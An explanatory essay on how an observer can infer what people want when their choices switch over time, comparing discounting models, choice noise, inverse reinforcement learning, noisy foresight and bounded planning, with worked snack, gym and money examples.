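# Inferring what people want when their choices conflict over time: discounting, limited computation and changes of mind

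## Why conflicting choices are hard to interpret

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they choose. Economists do it to predict how people would respond to an untried tax, and engineers do it to decide which posts or driving routes to recommend. Most of this work relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that someone who takes A when they could have had B prefers A to B. This idea is hard to apply when the same person ranks A above B at one time and B above A at another, which we call a switch, whatever its cause. The person may have slipped, given in to temptation, not thought it through, learned something, or come to care about different things. What an observer should conclude about the person's wants depends on which of these happened.

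An office worker might order fruit on Monday for Friday afternoon, but take chocolate on Friday when both are on the table. The next Monday, they might order fruit again.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, observed something close to the first two steps in Amsterdam in the 1990s. They offered people free snacks at work, asked which snack they would want in a week's time, and then returned at the agreed time and let them choose again. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Among those who had ordered fruit, between 62% and 82% took an unhealthy snack on the day, depending on how hungry they were when they ordered and when they chose again. At most 8% of those who had ordered an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Overall, roughly 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit switched, compared with 5 of the 101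 who had ordered an unhealthy snack. The procedure may have influenced people in both directions, since many felt they ought to stick to their order and the researchers reminded them that they could have anything, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### What might explain the switch

There are five broad candidates:

- The worker made a random error. They like fruit slightly better, the two snacks are close, and on Friday the choice happened to fall the wrong way.
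- They discount the future, meaning that an outcome counts for less the further away it is. On Monday everything about both snacks is days off. On Friday the taste of the chocolate is immediate and the benefit of the fruit still is not.
- They have limited time and attention for working out consequences. Late on Friday afternoon they reach for the chocolate without considering dinner. The poor evaluation could also have come on Monday, if they ordered fruit without really picturing Friday.
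- Something changed in the meantime, either in what they knew or in what they happened to fancy. A colleague told them the apples were mealy, or they had skipped lunch.
- Their values changed for good. At some point that week they stopped caring about eating well.

The second fruit order counts against a lasting change of values, because someone who had stopped caring about their diet would have ordered chocolate. It does little to distinguish between the other four explanations.

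Hunger explains only part of what happened in Amsterdam. People who chose late in the afternoon took more unhealthy snacks than people who had just eaten lunch. But the switch also appeared among participants who were equally hungry on both occasions, and among those who were equally full on both. These people could have used their present appetite to predict what they would want in a week. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, who know the desire well but leave the self-control to a later self. This is plausible, but a person who evaluates a snack carelessly when it is a week away might make the same two choices.

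### Why a helper needs to know the cause

A helper who can put only one snack on the Friday table should bring fruit if Friday's chocolate was a slip, better apples if the apples were mealy, and chocolate if the worker's values have changed. If the worker had missed lunch, it would help to know whether they will miss it again. If the worker failed to think, the helper should presumably bring whatever the worker would have picked after thinking. Discounting is harder because the Monday and Friday rankings may both be sincere, and the helper has to decide which one to serve.

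Misreading what someone wants can do harm even when the helper means well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. The paper models the same problem on online platforms. Each user has an impulsive part, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking part, which decides whether to stay only when the impulsive part is quiet. If the forward-looking part made every decision, longer sessions would mean happier users, and a platform could safely infer what users want from how they use it. With the impulsive part involved, sessions can lengthen while the user gets less out of them. The platform in the model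 cares only about its users' welfare, so the harm comes entirely from misreading their behaviour.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking part's preferences are the person's actual ones; they don't derive this from behaviour. They also warn against the opposite mistake of treating all consumption as temptation. For example, a host who refills the salad bowl is probably doing the right thing.

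### Describing choices over time

To compare the explanations, an observer needs a way to write them down. The basic quantity is utility, a number that is higher for outcomes a person values more.

Most decisions unfold in steps, and the standard way to describe them is as a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys its use in economics and machine learning. The process has states (the situations a person can be in), actions (what they can do in each state), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is the utility of taking an action in a given state. In the snack case, the state includes the day, the current order and how hungry the worker is, and the actions are ordering or taking one snack or the other. A rational planner picks actions to maximise the expected total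 of present and discounted future rewards. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of choosing optimally afterwards.

Discounting requires a discount function, which sets an outcome's weight according to its delay from the moment of choice. The standard function is exponential and gives a reward t days away a weight of δ^t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a reward four days away counts for about 66% of its full value.

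Exponential discounting allows for any amount of impatience, but it does not produce switches. Read and van Leeuwen give an example with a virtuous good worth 25 in the period when a person receives it and 200 in the next, and a tempting good worth 100 in each. Calling them fruit and chocolate, and the periods days, an exponential discounter values them like this:

| | δ = 0.9, eaten today | δ = 0.9, ordered four days ahead | δ = 0.5, eaten today | δ = 0.5, ordered four days ahead |
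| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit | 205 | 134.5 | 125 | 7.8 |
| Chocolate | 190 | 124.7 | 150 | 9.4 |

An exponential discounter prefers the same snack on Monday and Friday, fruit if patient and chocolate if impatient, because moving the snacks four days into the future multiplies both snacks' total discounted values by the same factor. Discounting can explain the worker's switch only if the discount function has another shape, such as the hyperbolic one, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

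### Allowing for noise

Real people do not pick the higher-valued option every time. The usual way to allow for this is softmax choice, also known as the logit or Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(αU), where U is its utility and α sets how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options this becomes

P(fruit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(U_fruit − U_chocolate))).

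Say fruit is worth 3 and chocolate 2. At α = 0 the worker chooses by coin flip. At α = 1 they take fruit 73% of the time, and at α = 3 about 95%. Larger gaps in utility also make errors rarer: if chocolate were worth only 1, the figure at α = 1 would be 88%. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the Greek letters. Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor, machine-learning papers often use it for the noise parameter, and behavioural economists use it for the extra weight on the present.)

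The formula has two interpretations. A perfect maximiser almost always has a single best action in any given state, so their behaviour should not be random. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists deal with this by supposing that the person knows things the observer does not, such as the worker's appetite on a particular Friday. Under a suitable assumption about how these hidden factors vary, the observer sees exactly the softmax probabilities even though the person never errs. Others attribute the same probabilities to mistakes. An economist and an engineer could therefore fit the same curve to the worker's choices and disagree about whether the worker ever made a mistake.

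### Working backwards from actions to goals

A model of planning runs forwards, from goals to actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people understand one another by running such a model in reverse. The machine-learning version of the idea goes by the name inverse reinforcement learning. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

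The last term is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The middle term, which comes from the planning model, is how likely a person with that goal would be to act as this person did.

In the snack example, suppose that the worker prefers either fruit or chocolate by one unit of utility, that the observer starts at even odds, and that α = 1. A worker who prefers fruit would choose fruit, chocolate, fruit with probability 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.14. For a worker who prefers chocolate, the probability is 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.05. The observer therefore ends up 73% confident that the worker prefers fruit. Friday's chocolate choice offsets one of the fruit choices, and the observer ignores the fact that one choice was for now and the others were for later.

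An inference about what someone wants can only be as good as the set of explanations the observer considers. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She might be moving erratically towards the same destination, or have changed her mind about where to go, or have just posted a letter and set off on her next errand. An observer who considers only fixed destinations has to treat the turn as erratic. To allow for the other two explanations, Baker and colleagues build models in which goals can change or include intermediate stops.

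### When the errors are not random

Many switches are too regular to be softmax noise. Suppose the worker repeats the same pattern for ten weeks, ordering fruit each time and then eating chocolate. An observer who assumes that each snack has one fixed utility, plus noise, will conclude that the worker values the two equally. The observer will then give each snack a 50% chance on every occasion, even though anyone who looked at the calendar could predict each choice perfectly.

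The Amsterdam data fail the same test. If a person chooses fruit independently with a fixed probability p on each occasion, they are as likely to order fruit and then take chocolate as to do the reverse, since each has probability p(1 − p). Equal noise on both days should therefore produce about as many switchers in each direction, however much people's tastes vary. Among participants who were equally hungry both times, roughly 32 switched from fruit to chocolate and 3 switched from chocolate to fruit.

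The observer in that example ends up unsure, but an observer can also reach the wrong conclusion. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) ask what an observer would infer about someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets their own behaviour. Such people are common. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues report in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, using a 2022 national survey, that 67.7% of American adults who smoked wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. These are self-reports, and some respondents may have given the answer that sounded better, but it seems unlikely that half of all smokers try to quit without wanting to.

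If the observer applies the softmax model to one of these smokers, again with α = 1, a utility gap of one unit and even odds at the start, each day of smoking multiplies the odds that the person prefers smoking by about 2.7. After thirty days of smoking, the odds are about ten trillion to one. The error always points the same way, so it adds up instead of cancelling out as random errors would, and more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Checking the model's predictions doesn't expose the problem, because the person keeps smoking as predicted. As Evans and colleagues note, a model can predict someone's choices well and still fail to identify what they value.

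The noise assumption remains standard. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Developers usually fix one noise parameter for all comparisons, which amounts to treating every bias as uniform random error. Horter, Markham and colleagues instead have another language model estimate how likely each comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias, and give suspect comparisons less weight. The models they train this way favour biased answers less often. However, they simulated the biased judgements and tested the method on questions with known correct answers, which choices between snacks don't have. Giving Friday's chocolate less weight would also discard any evidence it gives of how strongly chocolate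 tempts this person.

People can make systematic errors because they are still learning, not because they are biased. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people are approximately optimal, which is false of anyone still learning how to get what they want. A newcomer to an office who keeps ordering the wrong snack will make fewer mistakes as the weeks pass, so their early choices should be interpreted differently from their later ones.

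Evans and colleagues instead keep Bayes' rule but change the model of planning it uses. They model how a person who discounts hyperbolically or has false beliefs would choose, then infer the person's preferences and departure from optimality together. This lets an observer consider the possibility that the smoker would rather not smoke, provided the observer can specify exactly how such a person would come to light the next cigarette.

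## Switches that come from discounting

A person who discounts exponentially never switches, as the fruit and chocolate example showed. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz proved that no other discount function has this property, provided an outcome's weight depends only on its delay. A person who uses any other function will reverse their ranking of some pairs of options as the options get closer, even if they learn nothing new and their tastes stay the same.

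### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Write d(t) for the weight of a reward t days away, with d(0) = 1. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, call a discount function temporally consistent if shifting two sequences of rewards by the same number of days never changes which one the person prefers. The proof that only exponential weights pass this test goes back to Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He used calculus, but the reason fits in a few lines:

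1. Someone is choosing between a reward x in t days and a larger reward y one day later. They prefer x if x·d(t) > y·d(t+1), which is the same as x/y > d(t+1)/d(t).
2. The ratio on the right is the share of a reward's weight that survives one more day of waiting. Suppose it is 0.5 when t = 0 and 0.9 when t = 30.
3. Pick rewards with x/y = 0.8. The person prefers x at t = 0, because 0.8 is more than 0.5, and prefers y at t = 30, because 0.8 is less than 0.9. They will switch.
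4. The same trick works whenever the ratio differs between two delays. To rule out switches, it has to be the same number δ at every delay. Then d(1) = δ, d(2) = δ², and in general d(t) = δ^t.

Strotz explained the result with calendar years. In 1956, a consistent person weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way they will in 1957, so when 1957 arrives they have no reason to change how they planned to split their spending between the two years.

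The condition that weight depends only on delay matters, because weight can also depend on the date. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because that is his birthday, or because the day is close. Only the second reason gets stronger as the day approaches. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a person can attach any weights to calendar dates and stay consistent, as long as they keep the same relative weights as time passes. A worker who counts Friday's pleasures double because it is Friday might well order chocolate on Monday and eat it on Friday, but one who counts pleasures double because they are happening today could order fruit and then eat chocolate.

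### The hyperbola and the extra weight on now

The best-known alternative to exponential discounting is the hyperbolic function, 1/(1 + kt). If k = 1 and delays are in days, a person offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow values the first at $100 and the second at $110/2 = $55, so they take the $100. (This discounting is far steeper than is realistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, the $100 is worth $100/31, or $3.23, and the $110 is worth $110/32, or $3.44, so the person now prefers to wait the extra day for the $110.

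Economists mostly use a simpler function, which Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took from a model of how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The δ is ordinary exponential discounting. The β is a number below 1 that applies once to everything that isn't happening now, and economists call the resulting tilt present bias. With the values Laibson uses to draw the curve, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, and with periods of one day, the two functions compare as follows:

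| When the $100 arrives | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $110 a day later | Beta-delta: $100 | Beta-delta: $110 a day later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 100 | 55 | 100 | 65.3 |
| In 5 days | 16.7 | 15.7 | 57.1 | 62.1 |
| In 9 days | 10 | 10 | 54.8 | 59.7 |
| In 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 | 44.4 | 48.3 |

The hyperbolic discounter's ranking flips when the smaller payment is nine days away. The beta-delta discounter's ranking flips only when the smaller payment is available immediately, because β multiplies both payments and cancels out as long as both are in the future.

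Beta-delta discounting also explains the office worker's switch from fruit to chocolate. As before, fruit is worth 25 on the day it is eaten and 200 the day after, chocolate is worth 100 on each day, and δ = 0.9. If β = 0.5, fruit is worth 67.3 on Monday and chocolate 62.3, so the worker orders fruit. On Friday, fruit is worth 115 and chocolate 145, so the worker prefers chocolate. Any β below about 0.83 would produce the same switch.

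It is unclear which function describes people better. In *Present Bias* (2015), O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people depart from exponential discounting mostly by giving extra weight to the present, which favours beta-delta, but they concede that little direct evidence compares the two. They count it as support for beta-delta if the switches largely disappear when experimenters delay both payments. The psychiatrist George Ainslie defends the hyperbola in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), citing people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Beta-delta rules this out because no payment in either choice is immediate.

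However, these choices were about money, which O'Donoghue and Rabin think is a poor test. People discount enjoyment and effort according to when they happen, but someone who can save or borrow should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates and spend it when they like. The $100 and $110 example above illustrates discounting only if the person spends the money on the day it comes.

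An observer can sometimes rule out exponential discounting without seeing a switch. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who cares 1% more about today than tomorrow. If this person discounted exponentially, a day one year away would have a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, so they would care roughly 40 times more about today than about that day. Hardly anyone is that impatient over a year, though many people are noticeably impatient over a day.

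### Three ways to act on the same preferences

A discount function ranks a person's options at each moment. When the rankings from different moments conflict, what the person does also depends on whether they see the conflict coming and whether they can hold themselves to a plan.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym. A person first chooses whether to buy a membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home. If they buy, they then choose whether to exercise, which has a reward of −16, or go home. Exercising also brings a reward of 30 in the following period. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The person discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t).

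At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Buying and then going home is worth −1, and going straight home is worth 0, so the full plan is best. Once the person has bought the membership, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one period away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is still worth 0, so the person would rather go home.

Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent who could have these preferences:

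- A resolute agent chooses the plan that is best from the start and sticks to it, whatever they come to prefer later.
- A naive agent also chooses the plan that looks best now, but does so afresh at every step, always assuming that they will follow through.
- A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what they will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

| | At the start | After buying | Value of the outcome, seen from the start |
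| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Never gets this far | 0 |

Only the naive agent visibly abandons a plan. The resolute agent exercises even though their current discount function makes them prefer to leave. The sophisticated agent never joins, and so looks just like someone who doesn't care about fitness.

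Sophisticated agents work out what they will do at the last step, use that to work out the step before, and continue back to the present. This can save them from expensive delays. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, gives the example of a library fine that costs $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after, for a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. A naive borrower plans to pay next week, because $15 then feels like $7.50 now. When next week comes, $25 a week later feels like $12.50, so they put it off again and pay $25. A sophisticated borrower foresees the second delay, so they compare $10 now with $25 in two weeks, which feels like $12.50, and pay at once.

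But foresight can make things worse. Collins gives the same person a choice between a film worth 6 today, one worth 10 next week and one worth 16 in two weeks. The naive viewer plans to wait for the best film, but gives in next week and watches the middling one. The sophisticated viewer knows that waiting would get them only the middling film. Today that film is worth 5 to them, less than the 6 they can have now, so they watch the worst film immediately.

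Naive agents can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that values rewards at the current step and the next one equally and ignores all later rewards. At each step it can collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one, with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 would wait twice and take 3/4.

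No person would wait forever, but milder procrastination is common. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that someone can wrongly predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet or quit smoking tomorrow. An exponential discounter would not keep making that mistake, and neither would a sophisticated discounter, who foresees their own future choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin also allow for people between naive and sophisticated, who know they will be tempted but underestimate how much.

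### Why anyone would pay to lose an option

The sophisticated agent stays away from the gym only because they can't trust themselves to exercise. If they could, the full plan would be worth 1 to them, compared with 0 for going home. So they would give up as much as 1 at the start for anything that guaranteed they would exercise.

A commitment is a step taken now that removes or penalises a later option. Suppose the gym offers a contract with a penalty of 2 for leaving without exercising. Once the person has bought the membership, leaving has a value of −2 to them and exercising has a value of −1, so they exercise and never pay the penalty. A sophisticated agent would pay extra for this contract. A naive agent expects to exercise anyway and would see no reason to pay for it, even though they, unlike the sophisticated agent, would waste the membership fee without it.

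Strotz opens his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up and to ignore him if he begs for release. Strotz bound himself too, by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest he could have used. When people can't bind themselves like this, he expected those with insight into themselves to choose the best plan they would actually follow, as the sophisticated agent does in the gym example.

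On this account, it is puzzling that people don't commit themselves more often. Strotz attributed this to uncertainty. Someone who might twist an ankle has a good reason not to sign a contract that fines them for missing the gym, and people will often pay to keep their options open. But *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) still lists the rarity of pure commitment in markets as an open question.

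Laibson argues that assets which are hard to sell, such as houses and pensions, work as commitments to save, though they may not look like commitments. In his model, money from such an asset arrives one period after the owner decides to sell, so the owner can't spend it on impulse. By his count, over two-thirds of the domestic assets American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid.

Holding illiquid assets is weak evidence that people are sophisticated. As O'Donoghue and Rabin note, these assets usually pay a higher return, and a naive person would be happy to hold them because they don't expect to want the money soon. Similarly, someone who keeps buying small packets of snacks when large ones are cheaper per gram may be protecting themselves from overeating, or may wrongly predict each time that they won't want more.

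Ainslie thinks that people can also hold themselves to a plan without any outside device, by treating today's choice as a precedent. He imagines an angel telling a smoker who is trying to quit that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse today's cigarette. The same would be true if the angel told her that she would never smoke again after today. Refusing seems worthwhile only if today's choice affects what she can expect of herself later.

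Hyperbolic discounting explains why seeing the choices as a series would help people wait for larger rewards. Suppose a reward of 10, ten days away, competes with a reward of 1.5 now, and the same choice recurs every ten days. With k = 0.9, the large reward is worth 1 today, so a person who considers this choice alone takes the 1.5. If they decide four rounds together, the large rewards are worth 2.15 in total and the small ones 1.78, so they choose to wait. Grouping the choices favors the large rewards because the hyperbola falls slowly at long delays. An exponential discounter who also valued the first large reward at 1 would still choose the small rewards, which would be worth 1.67 in total, compared with 1.11 for the large ones.

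Some experiments support this. Ainslie reports that students chose larger, later rewards more often when they made five choices at once than when they made them one at a time. Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water did the same over sets of three trials. He concedes that beta-delta discounting can produce the effect in people who discount slowly beyond the present, so his case for hyperbolic discounting depends on his claim that people have to learn such patience.

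### Conflicting selves, or a description of choices

If the discounting account is right, the Monday worker and the Friday worker disagree about how much Friday's taste should count against Saturday's benefit. On Monday, the worker counts Saturday δ times as much as Friday, but on Friday only βδ times as much. Laibson models this as a game between successive selves, each in control for one period. Ainslie describes the relationship as "limited warfare", in which the selves may all want long-term sobriety but disagree about drinking tonight. Strotz called a person over time "an infinity of individuals".

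On this view, the worker need not have made a mistake on either day. O'Donoghue and Rabin also treat a person's preferences as differing over time, but they recommend judging welfare by the long-run preferences, with β set to 1.

Ainslie's strongest evidence that hyperbolic discounting is a basic feature of motivation comes from animals. Pigeons, like people, switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as the sooner one approaches, and culture or an experimenter's hints can't explain this in pigeons. Hyperbolas also tend to fit the choices of both animals and people better than exponential curves do. These findings make it hard to dismiss the switches as an artefact of how researchers question people, but they don't show that hyperbolic discounting causes them.

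Saying that the worker took the chocolate because their β is 0.5 explains very little if that choice is the only evidence for the β. A critic could therefore say that the curve merely redescribes the choices. One reply is that β and δ can be estimated from different decisions and then used to predict others. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of households that borrow on credit cards while saving for retirement. The borrowing mostly reflects how they trade the present against the future, and the saving mostly reflects how they trade one future date against another. A single pair of values that accounts for both does more than restate one choice.

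Still, a model can predict choices well without being right about their cause. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused preferences" for the family of models in which people are more impatient when choosing for now than when choosing for later. They avoid the word "bias" because it implies the behaviour is a mistake. The family includes models in which people feel temptation only when an option is at hand, doubt that a promised reward will arrive, or misjudge time or the future. In some of these models, a person's choices conflict even though their preferences never do.

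Doubt about promises can produce the same switch as discounting. Suppose someone doesn't discount at all but thinks that any promise of later payment has a one-in-five chance of falling through, however long the wait. They prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the promised $110 has an expected value of only $88. If both payments are delayed by a month, both are promises, and they prefer the $110, because its expected value is still $88 while that of the $100 falls to $80. A beta-delta discounter with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 would make exactly the same choices. If the $100 is available when the month is up, this person will take it. Their earlier self wouldn't object, because they would have agreed all along that $100 in hand is better than a promise of $110.

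The same pattern can appear when nobody has to wait. The economist Enke reports that the usual discounting anomalies also arise when people value rewards that shrink in repeated steps but are paid immediately, and that errors on these problems strongly predict how people choose over time. This suggests that some apparent impatience is as-if discounting, caused by imprecise evaluation of future outcomes.

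## Switches that come from limited computation

People can switch even if they care about the future exactly as much as the present and their values never change. They may switch because their errors in judging outcomes depend on how far off the outcomes are. People lack the time and attention to work out what every option would bring, so they guess, look only a few steps ahead or use a rule of thumb. Any of these can lead them to rank fruit above chocolate on Monday and below it on Friday.

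If a worker has stable, patient values but ranks the same two snacks differently on two days, he must have misjudged them on at least one of those days, whereas a hyperbolic discounter can change his ranking without misjudging either snack.

### Guessing what the future will be worth

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a driver who sees a pothole ahead, thinks it is small and keeps going. A moment later the driver sees that it is very large, but by then it is too late to avoid it. Nobody would conclude that the driver didn't care about the damage because it lay in the future. Gabaix and Laibson argue that much apparent impatience could have the same cause, and they model a person who gives future rewards full weight but can only guess how good they will be. The model works like this:

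1. The person knows roughly what rewards of a given kind are worth. Some trips to Philadelphia are better than others, for example, and their values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_u². This is the prior.
2. The person imagines a particular reward t days away, whose true value is u. This produces a signal s, which is right on average but noisy. The further away the reward is, the harder it is to imagine, so the variance of the noise is σ_ε²t. An immediate reward has no noise.
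3. The best estimate is an average of μ and s, with each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). The weight on the signal is (1/σ_ε²t) / (1/σ_ε²t + 1/σ_u²), which simplifies to D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u².
4. The estimate is therefore μ + D(t)(s − μ). Since signals are right on average, people facing this reward will on average estimate its value as μ + D(t)(u − μ).

If μ is zero, the average estimate is u/(1 + αt). This is the hyperbolic discounter's formula with α in place of k, although the person in the model doesn't discount. They give a distant reward a low estimate because they can't tell whether it is unusually good, so they assume it is closer to ordinary. This is as-if discounting, because an observer who assumed that the person discounts would recover exactly the discount function 1/(1 + αt) from their choices.

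Suppose α = 0.1 and μ = 0, and the person can have either a reward truly worth 5 or one truly worth 7 that comes ten days later. When the first reward is immediate, the average estimates are 5 and 7/2 = 3.5, so most people take the 5. When both rewards are delayed by another thirty days, the average estimates are 5/4 = 1.25 and 7/5 = 1.4, which favours the 7.

The office worker's switch works the same way. As before, fruit is worth 25 on the day and 200 the day after, and chocolate is worth 100 on each day. A patient worker should prefer the fruit, which is worth 225 in total, to the chocolate, which is worth 200. If α = 0.5 and the worker imagines each day's enjoyment separately, the average estimates on Monday are 65.5 for fruit and 61.9 for chocolate. On Friday they are 158.3 and 166.7, so the worker switches to chocolate. This happens because the worker can now judge the taste of the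 chocolate exactly but still has to guess at Saturday's benefit from the fruit.

These are averages, and each person's choice depends on what they happen to imagine. If the true values of rewards have a standard deviation of 5, about 52% of people would pick the 7 thirty days ahead, and 73% would take the 5 on the day. About 33% would switch from the 7 to the 5, and about 9% would switch the other way. So errors can produce lopsided switching. The earlier argument that random errors should cause equal numbers of switches in each direction depended on equal noise on both occasions, but here the second choice is less noisy.

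### Why this person would not tie their own hands

Waiting to choose is usually the better policy for people who don't know the true values, even though those who end up with the 5 would have done better to bind themselves to the 7. With the same numbers, and averaging over all the pairs of rewards they might face, choosing thirty days ahead gets them a reward worth 1.34. Choosing when the first reward is immediate gets them 2.44, and perfect foresight would get them 2.82. Waiting goes wrong for this pair because 7 is an unusually good reward. Rewards that look like a 7 from ten days away have an average true value of only 3.5.

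Gabaix and Laibson therefore predict that people with noisy foresight will never pay to remove an option. They suggest this may explain why markets offer so little pure commitment. In experiments, people show some interest in commitment but will usually pay little or nothing for it. This counts against the idea that most people who switch are sophisticated discounters, but it doesn't distinguish noisy foresight from naive discounting, because a naive discounter wouldn't pay either.

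The exact hyperbola assumes that the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, but the as-if discount rate still falls with delay if the variance grows more slowly. Exponential discounting, which produces no switches, would require the variance to grow exponentially, and Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions needed for this "heroic".

Noisy foresight can also produce a switch that discounting can't. Suppose α = 0.1 and events of some kind are worth 1 on average, but a particular event is truly worth −1. Twenty days ahead, the average estimate is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, so people tend to agree to it. At ten days the estimate is zero, and after that they want to get out of it. Similarly, a dull event worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is. A discount function multiplies an event's value by a positive number, so it can make a bad event look less bad from a distance but never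 good. It can make a plan look good from a distance when the costs and benefits come at different times, as with the gym.

If impatience comes from poor foresight, it should shrink when foresight improves. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted delayed rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract on-screen task, but very little when the same choice was presented as foraging. People with higher IQ scores also tend to be more patient, as do people who have had longer to think. The monkey experiment seems to be better evidence than the IQ scores, because intelligence could be correlated with patience for many reasons, whereas the same monkeys became patient when the task made sense to them.

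When people can't foresee how much they will want something, they may also rely on whatever is easiest to judge, such as how much they want it now. Gabaix and Laibson show that a person who uses their current desire as a guide will look impatient and will also expect their tastes to change less than they will. This fits the snack study in Amsterdam, where people's hunger when they ordered affected what they ordered for the following week.

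*Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) derives a hyperbola without relying on noise, for a person who starts out giving every period equal weight. In this model, a single reward T periods away gets a weight of 1/(1 + Te^(−v)), where v is higher for better rewards. T is multiplied by about 0.37 when v = 1 and by about 0.14 when v = 2, so the person looks more patient about larger rewards. People tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which a hyperbola with a single fixed k can't explain.

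### Planning only a few steps ahead

A person can also correctly value every reward they consider and still fail to consider others. Skalse and Abate define a bounded planner as someone who gives full weight to every reward up to some number of steps ahead and no weight to later rewards.

In their gym example, buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit one step later 30. A planner who counts only the current reward and the next one gets −1 − 16 = −17 for buying and exercising, against 0 for going home, so they refuse the membership. If somebody gives them a membership, the benefit becomes the next reward after exercising, so they count it. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30 = 14, and they exercise. The naive hyperbolic discounter does the reverse, buying the membership and then going home.

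| Rewards the planner counts | Offered a membership | Given a membership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current only | Goes home | Goes home |
| Current and next | Goes home | Exercises |
| Current and next two | Buys it | Exercises |

Only the middle planner behaves inconsistently. The planner who sees less far ahead never finds a reason to exercise, and the one who sees further knows the whole plan from the start. A little more foresight can therefore create a conflict.

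A bounded planner can back out of plans too. Suppose someone who agrees to give a talk gets a utility of 1 from the pleasure of being invited, 0 the next day, and −5 the day after that from preparing it. They can also withdraw on the second day for a utility of −2. If they count only today and tomorrow, they accept. The next day they also count the −5, so they withdraw. This looks much like the person who joins the gym and never goes. The direction of the switch therefore depends on whether a benefit or a drawback enters their planning horizon next, and seeing someone abandon a plan does not rule out a short horizon.

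Counting only the current reward and the next one is mathematically equivalent to discounting with weights of 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The agent in the previous section that kept waiting for a slightly larger reward and never collected anything had these weights. But a discounter has considered the benefit of exercise and given it a low weight, while a bounded planner hasn't considered it and might buy the membership if someone pointed it out.

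The two also respond differently to higher stakes. If the benefit of exercise were 300 instead of 30, the hyperbolic discounter would buy the membership and use it. The planner who counts only two rewards would still refuse, however large the benefit, because they never look far enough ahead to count it. Real people presumably don't have such a sharp cut-off, and most would look further ahead if they suspected that something important was there. An observer can allow for this by inferring the person's planning depth along with what they want.

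### Rules of thumb

Both of these models still have people adding up values. Rubinstein (2003), in *Economics and Psychology*, doubts that people do this when they choose between payments at different dates. He proposes that they go through three stages:

1. If one payment is both larger and sooner, they take it.
2. Otherwise, they check whether the two amounts seem similar and whether the two dates seem similar. If only one of these pairs seems similar, they ignore it and decide by the other.
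3. If that doesn't settle it, they use some other criterion.

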